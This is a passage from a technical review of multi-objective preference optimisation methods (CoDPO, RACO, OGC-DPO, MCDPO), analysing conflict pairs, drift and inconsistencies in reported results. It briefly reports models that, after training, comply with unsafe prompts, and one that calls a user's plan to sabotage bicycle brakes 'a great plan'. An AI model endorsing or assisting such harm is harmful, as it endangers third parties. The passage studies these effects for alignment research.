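Ordinary DPO's gain here was mostly a stronger preference for detailed wrong answers. Hard filtering taught the model to prefer right answers in both kinds of pair, and few developers would consider that a loss. Math-Calc has the same problem, because nobody wants more calculations if the result is wrong. A loss from filtering is a more credible concern on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, where a longer response can be better.

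### Two different results for ordinary DPO

In a second set of experiments, Liu and Yan compared CoDPO with other methods on four of the datasets. They report two to three times as much drift for ordinary DPO as in the first set. The table gives the drift in characters for HelpSteer2 and in percentage points of wrong answers for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO, first set | Ordinary DPO, second set | Weights only | Full CoDPO |
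|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +20 | +59 | +20 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K | +5.9 | +12.9 | +10.5 | +8.2 |
| ARC | +1.9 | +5.5 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
| Math-Calc | +2.6 | +7.1 | +6.8 | +6.6 |

CoDPO reduced drift, measured against the second set, by 68% on HelpSteer2, 36% on GSM8K, 16% on ARC and 7% on Math-Calc, but drift stayed positive on all four. Measured against the first set, drift was higher with CoDPO than with ordinary DPO on GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, and slightly lower on HelpSteer2.

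Liu and Yan don't explain the difference when they present the results. The difference also appears outside ordinary DPO. On HelpSteer2, an average weight of 0.7 gave a drift of −5 characters in the first set, while the calculated weight of 0.71 gave +20 in the second. The second set may have used longer training or other settings.

Yet the probability of the chosen response under ordinary DPO is identical in both sets, to three decimal places, on all four datasets. On GSM8K, this is hard to reconcile with the larger drift. If each pair has one right and one wrong answer, the share of wrong answers can rise by more than the probability of the chosen response only if the model becomes less likely to give the chosen answer in the consistent pairs. In the second set, the share of wrong answers rises by 12.9 points and the probability of the chosen response by only 10.2, although training on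 consistent pairs is partly meant to make their chosen answers more likely.

One possible explanation is that the probabilities for ordinary DPO come from the first set and the drift figures from new runs. If so, CoDPO's apparent advantage of 7 to 11 points over ordinary DPO in preference learning would partly reflect different training. Repeating both methods with the same settings and reporting both measures from the same runs would settle this.

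The weights had a less predictable effect when Liu and Yan changed the model or the loss. They used the same HelpSteer2 pairs with three other models and three alternatives to the DPO loss. The weights reduced upward drift in every case, but the remaining drift ranged from −36 characters with one loss to +45 with one of the models. The diagnostic ratio was 0.71 throughout because it depends only on the data, so a developer cannot use it to determine how much correction a particular model needs.

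### MODPO, rewarded soups and constrained DPO

The comparison also included MODPO, rewarded soups and three constrained versions of DPO. SafeDPO, by Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues, flips the label when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and adds a safety margin to the loss, as *BSO* (2026) describes. PD-DPO, by Yihan Du and colleagues, limits the model's expected cost. C2-DPO, by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues, limits how the probabilities of the two responses can move away from their values under the reference model. *C-3DPO* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the method, introduced these limits to stop the probabilities from collapsing.

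| Method | HelpSteer2: drift | Chosen response | GSM8K: drift | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 45.4% | – | 35.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | +59 | 56.6% | +12.9 | 45.3% |
| SafeDPO | −132 | 43.7% | −35.3 | 28.4% |
| PD-DPO | −128 | 45.2% | −36.0 | 28.9% |
| C2-DPO | about 0 | 45.7% | +0.4 | 35.3% |
| MODPO | −74 | 50.2% | −18.0 | 36.5% |
| Rewarded soups | +3 | 50.9% | +1.8 | 40.6% |
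| CoDPO | +18.7 | 64.0% | +8.2 | 55.1% |

CoDPO has the highest probability for the chosen response on all four datasets, but this measure puts SafeDPO and PD-DPO at a disadvantage. On GSM8K, these two methods cut the probability of a wrong answer from 36.3% to about 1% or less. The chosen response in every conflict pair is the wrong answer, so a model that always prefers the right answer can score at most 29%. Both methods came within a point of this limit. They solved the task they were designed for, and their low scores only reflect how many of the labels favour wrong answers.

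MODPO's result depends on its weights. Liu and Yan show the setting they say has the smallest drift in either direction. They also mention settings that beat CoDPO on preference learning, with roughly 1.5 to 5 times CoDPO's drift. However, 1.5 times CoDPO's drift would be smaller than the drift they show for MODPO on any of the four datasets. A fairer comparison would tune MODPO until its drift matched CoDPO's.

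Rewarded soups is the strongest alternative for a developer who wants practically no drift. It kept about half of ordinary DPO's gain on each of the four datasets, with drift close to zero. CoDPO learned more of the preferences but also drifted more.

### Judging new answers

The experiments so far measured drift on the training pairs, but the theory is about the cost of the responses the model writes. The two can differ widely. If the responses in a pair have 1,000 and 1,400 characters, the measured length must lie between those values even if the trained model now writes responses of 2,000 characters.

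Other work on DPO shows that this is a practical concern. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how the probability lost through likelihood displacement can shift to responses unlike any in the data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts for which a model first wrote two refusals but complied after DPO. If both responses in a pair are refusals, a safety cost calculated from that pair stays low however dangerous the new answers become. Learning the given pairs better doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example in which the model with the worse (higher) DPO loss wins 67% of comparisons with the original model, while the one with the lower loss wins 54%.

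Liu and Yan generated new answers to all 7,220 HelpSteer2 prompts and had a judge model, JudgeLM-13B, compare them. CoDPO won more comparisons than it lost against every other method. It won 52% to 86% of comparisons against SafeDPO, PD-DPO and MODPO, but 75% to 77% of those against ordinary DPO, C2-DPO and rewarded soups were ties. GPT-4o, as a second judge, also rated CoDPO and ordinary DPO as tied, and preferred CoDPO to MODPO by 44.9% to 3.9%.

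The ties between CoDPO and ordinary DPO are weak evidence of how much preference learning CoDPO preserves in practice, though Liu and Yan take them as a sign that it reduces drift without a detectable change in quality. The judge also called about three quarters of the comparisons between CoDPO and C2-DPO ties, even though C2-DPO had barely moved from the starting model. It evidently could not detect much difference between a model trained with CoDPO and one that had learned almost nothing from the pairs. Since the aim on HelpSteer2 was to limit length, the average length of these new answers would be a more direct test.

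## Seeking out informative conflict pairs (2026)

CoDPO uses one preference label per pair. Two other methods from 2026 use a separate label for each objective, so a conflict pair can have opposite labels. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed RACO, which keeps all these labels and resolves the disagreement when it combines the objectives' gradients. OGC-DPO, by Vu and colleagues, also chooses which labels to collect, many of them on conflict pairs.

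### RACO: a separate gradient for each objective

RACO computes a DPO loss and its gradient $g_i$ for each objective $i$. With the developer's weights $w_i$, the sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ is the gradient of ordinary weighted DPO, which can improve one objective at the expense of another. RACO adds a correction in three steps:

1. Consider mixtures $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, where the $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. Find the mixture that minimises $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.
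2. Clip each $p_i$ so that it doesn't exceed the developer's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$. Call the resulting mixture $\tilde G$.
3. Move the parameters against $g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\tilde G/\lVert \tilde G\rVert$.

Without the clipping, this is CAGrad, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for training one network on several tasks. CAGrad looks for the update within a distance of $c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$ from $g_0$ that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad can give a large share of the correction to an objective with little weight, and clipping limits that share.

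They illustrate this with two prompts on which two objectives always want opposite responses. The weights are 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | Steps | Loss of objective 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss of objective 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad | 1 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO | 1 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
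| Weighted sum | 100 | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 100 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 100 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad's first step lowers both losses, although the objectives disagree on every pair. This is possible because the model already strongly favours objective 2's choice on one of the prompts. Weakening that preference raises objective 2's loss slightly and lowers objective 1's loss a lot, and the step lowers objective 2's loss on the other prompt. RACO's first step instead raises objective 1's loss, and by more than the plain weighted sum does, because the clipped correction mostly follows the more heavily weighted objective.

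### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss $L_w$ is zero. Such a point is Pareto-critical, which means that no small step would lower every objective's loss at a first-order rate. With a small enough step size $\eta$, the smallest gradient in $T$ steps satisfies

$$\min_{t<T} \lVert \nabla L_w(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta(1-c^2)T}.$$

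The result shows that the correction does no lasting damage, but not that it helps. Setting $c$ to zero gives ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss, which has the same guarantee with a tighter bound. The proof uses only the fact that the correction is shorter than $g_0$, so it would hold even for a correction in a random direction.

A second theorem, for two objectives, shows that the guaranteed drop in the weighted loss per step is at least as large with clipping as with CAGrad. The comparison is based on how closely the correction follows $g_0$, so the best possible correction would point along $g_0$ and ignore the conflict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers full gradients, not the small random batches used in practice, and that a Pareto-critical model need not be on the Pareto front.

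### RACO on summaries and safety

The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each pair had one label for the summary that humans judged better and another for the shorter summary. The two labels differed on 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B models with RACO, with weighted DPO, and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When the weights were unequal, weighted DPO and AMoPO generally improved the objective with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models.

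The measure they used limits what this result shows about conflict pairs. For each objective, it is the average of $\sigma(\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs. On a pair with opposite labels, the two objectives' values always add up to one, so if both averages rise, the model must have come to prefer the chosen summary more strongly on the consistent pairs. Weighted DPO could in principle have learned the same thing, which suggests that RACO prevents the conflict pairs from disturbing what the model learns from the consistent ones.

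RACO also had a better front for summary quality and faithfulness. But Lee and colleagues had found hardly any trade-off between those two objectives, so this is a weak test of how well a method handles conflict.

The test of helpfulness and harmlessness used BeaverTails, with GPT-5.1 as a judge that put harmlessness first. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with the two other methods, across four models. With equal weights, its win rate fell below 50% in three of the eight pairings of model and rival method, but never below 47%. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each is based on at most 166 comparisons and has a sampling error of about four percentage points. Most of the results near 50% therefore don't show a clear difference between the methods.

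In one example from the helpfulness-weighted models, a user says they plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model calls it a great plan, the weighted DPO model warns of trouble and then suggests that the other person may be new to bike maintenance, and the RACO model tells the user not to do it.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a model can handle conflict pairs. Because they trained on all the pairs throughout, the experiments don't show whether the model would have done better without the conflict pairs.

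### OGC-DPO: choosing both the pair and the objective

With several objectives, fully labelling a pair requires one judgement per objective. Active preference learning requires fewer judgements because it collects only the labels likely to change the model most. Each query in OGC-DPO combines one pair with one objective, so an annotator can judge which of two responses is more harmless without also judging which is more helpful.

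Its score builds on the expected gradient described earlier, which is $(q - p_k)$ times a direction that all objectives share. Here $q$ is the model's probability of preferring the first response, and $p_k$ is the probability that a label for objective $k$ favours it. The residual $|q - p_k|$ measures the disagreement between the model and objective $k$. If both probabilities are 0.5, the residual is zero even though the label is completely uncertain, because the updates from the two possible labels cancel on average.

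The true $p_k$ is unknown, so Vu and colleagues estimate it with a small LoRA adapter for each objective. They train these adapters with DPO on the labels collected so far.

The second part of the score is novelty. OGC-DPO compresses the gradient direction into 4,096 numbers by random projection and rescales it to length one, which gives a vector $\phi$. For each objective it keeps a coverage matrix of the queries already chosen:

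$$V_k = I + \sum_{\text{earlier queries for } k} (q-p_k)^2\,\phi\phi^\top, \qquad \text{score} = |q-p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1}\phi}.$$

The square root is 1 for a direction that no earlier query shares, and it shrinks as similar queries accumulate. Since each objective has its own matrix, a pair can be redundant for helpfulness and still new for harmlessness.

Coverage has little effect on any single choice. After one query with a residual of 0.3, the score of an identical query falls by only 4%, and halving the score takes about 33 such queries. Selection will depend mostly on the residual unless many pairs share nearly the same gradient direction.

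Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. OGC-DPO computes the score of every pair for every objective.
3. It takes the query with the highest score, updates that objective's coverage matrix, and repeats this until it has 300 queries.
4. It collects the 300 labels and updates the estimators.
5. It trains the model on these labels with DPO, using RACO's clipped rule with equal weights to combine the gradients.

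The first round uses random queries because the estimators have no data yet. Six rounds use 1,800 labels in total. Each estimator starts from 150 labels with two objectives, but from only 60 with five. An estimator that is wrong about a pair can produce a large residual, so a rule that selects pairs with large residuals will tend to select such errors as well.

### Why conflict pairs keep high scores

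Vu and colleagues show that the score favours conflict pairs, although nothing in it refers to conflict, because the model's probability cannot match the labels for both objectives when they differ. Suppose labels for one objective favour the first response with probability 0.8 and labels for the other with probability 0.2. The model's probability must then differ from at least one of these by 0.3 or more. The table compares this pair with one for which both probabilities are 0.8.

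| Model's probability | Residuals on the conflict pair | Residuals on the consistent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 and 0.6 | 0.0 and 0.0 |

The model starts at 0.5, where the two pairs have the same residuals. Once it has learned the consistent pair, further labels on that pair have no expected effect. The conflict pair always has at least one residual of 0.3 or more, so it stays eligible for selection unless its direction is already well covered. Vu and colleagues conclude that filtering removes exactly the pairs that are certain to give the model an expected update.

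However, an update that is certain to be non-zero isn't necessarily useful. With equal weights, a model at 0.5 has already reached the best compromise on this pair. The expected updates for the two objectives are equal and opposite there, so collecting both labels achieves nothing on average. But the residuals are still 0.3, and the score ignores their sign and rates each objective separately, so the method can keep collecting labels for the pair.

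Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones and give examples with reward-model scores. The scores in each example imply two label probabilities. The last column below is half the difference between them, which is the smallest the larger residual can be.

| Request | Responses | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Their description | Guaranteed residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
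| A senator's home address | An address; a refusal | +10.1 | −45.4 | Informative | 0.50 |
| Help with a phishing website | A refusal with a legal alternative; a bare refusal | +16.9 | −6.2 | Informative | 0.50 |
| Manipulating people emotionally | Two bare refusals | +2.0 | −2.6 | Uninformative | 0.41 |
| A senator's home address | Two refusals with the same ending | −0.3 | +2.7 | Uninformative | 0.25 |

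The second example shows that filtering can discard useful pairs. The refusal with an alternative is far more helpful than the bare refusal and only slightly less harmless, and most developers would want the model to learn it. But the third pair, two bare refusals that differ little, has a guaranteed residual almost as high as the first two. Even with perfect estimators, selecting pairs by this score would therefore use labels on some conflicts that Vu and colleagues consider uninformative.

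### The experiments with 1,800 labels

Vu and colleagues tested OGC-DPO on three models and three datasets, with two objectives for PKU-SafeRLHF, four for UltraFeedback and five for HelpSteer. ActiveDPO and APO are earlier methods that choose whole pairs and label them for every objective. The random baseline picks queries at random. The table shows the average reward across objectives, which is on a different scale for PKU-SafeRLHF than for the other two datasets.

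| Dataset | Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3.5 9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gemma 3 4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3.5 9B | 79.69 | 79.63 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 3B | 78.05 | 77.97 | 78.60 | 78.70 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 3 4B | 75.22 | 75.10 | 75.20 | 75.46 |
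| HelpSteer | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.46 | 69.41 | 69.45 | 69.55 |
| HelpSteer | Llama 3.2 3B | 69.38 | 69.38 | 69.44 | 69.67 |
| HelpSteer | Gemma 3 4B | 67.86 | 67.90 | 67.92 | 67.97 |

OGC-DPO has the highest average in every row, but its lead is convincing only on PKU-SafeRLHF. There it also clearly improves the weaker of the two objectives. With Llama, the lower reward is 7.66, compared with 5.30 for APO and 3.79 for random queries. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, its lead over the next best method is between 0.05 and 0.24 points, and the standard deviation of its result ranges from 0.05 to 0.33. These deviations come from repeated evaluations, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs.

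Random selection is the fairest baseline because, like OGC-DPO, it can label a pair for one objective without the other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this let both methods cover up to 300 pairs per round, while ActiveDPO and APO covered 150 with the same labelling budget. The amount of training could also differ, because the number of steps depends on the objective with the most labels. A round with 250 labels for one objective and 50 for the other has 96 steps, compared with 57 for an even split.

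The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the final answers, so a method that learns their preferences well will do well on this test even where they are wrong. One published example is a factual question about Silk Road, a former online black market. A correct answer received a harmlessness score of −9.6, lower than the −7.4 for an answer that gave the wrong date and made up the founders. In a partly independent check, GPT-4o compared each trained model with the starting model. OGC-DPO had the highest win rate in six of the nine settings, including all three on PKU-SafeRLHF.

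The differences on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer may be small simply because most of the labels were nearly random. Vu and colleagues draw each label at random, favouring the first response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$, and say that they use the raw score gap on every dataset. But the table shows raw scores multiplied by 100 for these two datasets, so a lead of 2 points is a raw gap of 0.02, which gives the better response the label only 50.5% of the time. In one example, a correct answer leads by 91 points on honesty over an answer that a banana is clothing, and even that gap gives the correct answer the label in only 71% of draws. If the labels did follow this rule, no selection method could have learned much from 1,800 of them, and the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 in the argument for conflict pairs would be impossible on these datasets.

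### Excluding the conflict pairs

To test whether conflict pairs help, Vu and colleagues ran a version of OGC-DPO that uses the reward models' scores to exclude them and puts the same budget toward consistent pairs. The average reward fell in all nine settings, with the largest drops on PKU-SafeRLHF with the Qwen and Llama models.

Nine results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance, even if most of the differences are small. But they don't show that conflict itself matters, because excluding conflict pairs also shrinks the pool the method chooses from, so it has to accept queries with lower scores. Removing the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the loss comes from the smaller pool.

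In the unrestricted version, conflict pairs made up 50 to 60% of the pairs selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29 to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58 to 80% on HelpSteer. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score picks such pairs without an explicit rule, but they don't report the share of conflict pairs in the whole pool, which is needed for comparison. With five unrelated objectives, about 94% of pairs would conflict by chance, so high shares can arise even if selection doesn't favor conflict pairs.

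### Why filtering helps in some experiments and hurts in others

These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, whose model kept its harmlessness when they trained it only on consistent pairs. The main difference is that they used ordinary DPO with one label per helpfulness pair, so nothing in the data counteracted the updates towards less harmless responses.

OGC-DPO can collect the opposing label, and its score makes this likely. If the model has moved to 0.8 on the conflict pair in the earlier table, the residual is zero for the objective it moved towards and 0.6 for the other. The method will then select the neglected objective for labelling, and the new label pulls the model back. This correction fits the large gains in the weaker objective on PKU-SafeRLHF. If conflict pairs are excluded, the model's preference on them depends on what it infers from the consistent pairs.

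It is less clear how much the clipped gradient rule contributes. All methods in the comparison used it, and Vu and colleagues report no run with a plain average of the gradients. The rule can do little for two labels on the same pair, because their gradients lie on a single line. It can find a joint improvement only by combining different pairs, as CAGrad did in the two-prompt example.

An experiment with image generators supports the idea that the form of the label matters. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion on pairs with a human preference label and four automatic scores. Their method, MCDPO, tells the model whether an image wins, loses or ties on each of the five, so a conflict pair no longer trains it to treat one image as better in every respect. When generating images, the user requests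 a win on all five. The table shows the average win rate against the original model, measured with six automatic scorers. Every run used the same number of pairs.

| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 78.7% | – |
| Conflict pairs only | 59.0% | 77.0% |

With ordinary DPO, filtering raised the win rate by 12 points, and training on conflict pairs alone lowered it by almost 8. With a separate label for each dimension, training on conflict pairs alone did nearly as well as training on the filtered data. The usefulness of conflict pairs can therefore depend on the training method.

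The comparison has some limits. MCDPO adds new parameters and an extra stage of supervised training. A version with the same design that used only the human label reached 73.5%, so about half of MCDPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on random pairs does not come from resolving conflicts. Four of the six scorers also supplied training labels. On the other two, MCDPO beat filtered DPO by 3.7 and 0.1 points. The table lacks a run of MCDPO on consistent pairs, which would show whether conflict pairs add anything once the labels are separate.

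Preference-paired fine-tuning applies a similar idea to text. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) argues that conflict pairs are particularly informative when the input specifies which preference applies. The method trains the model on the same situation twice, once with each of two opposing preferences in the input, and adds the two losses. OGC-DPO doesn't give its model this information, so the model has to produce one answer for both objectives. It can learn a compromise from conflict pairs, but not how to switch between the objectives.

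Filtering discards some comparisons that aren't in conflict. In reinforcement learning, one filter drops any response that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. *GPDPO* found that about 87% of the dropped responses were consistently better or worse than at least one other response to the same prompt. Those comparisons are consistent pairs, so recovering them doesn't contradict any of Xu and colleagues' claims.

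Liu and Yan also trained on one label per pair, and they measured the harm from hard filtering by how well the model had learned those labels, including the ones on conflict pairs. Vu and colleagues measured the average reward over all objectives, and Xu and colleagues measured harmlessness and helpfulness separately. A filtered model can do badly on the first measure and well on the last, so these results need not contradict each other. A direct comparison would require training a language model on the same pairs with one label each and with one label per objective, both with and without the conflict pairs, and scoring all four models in the same way.
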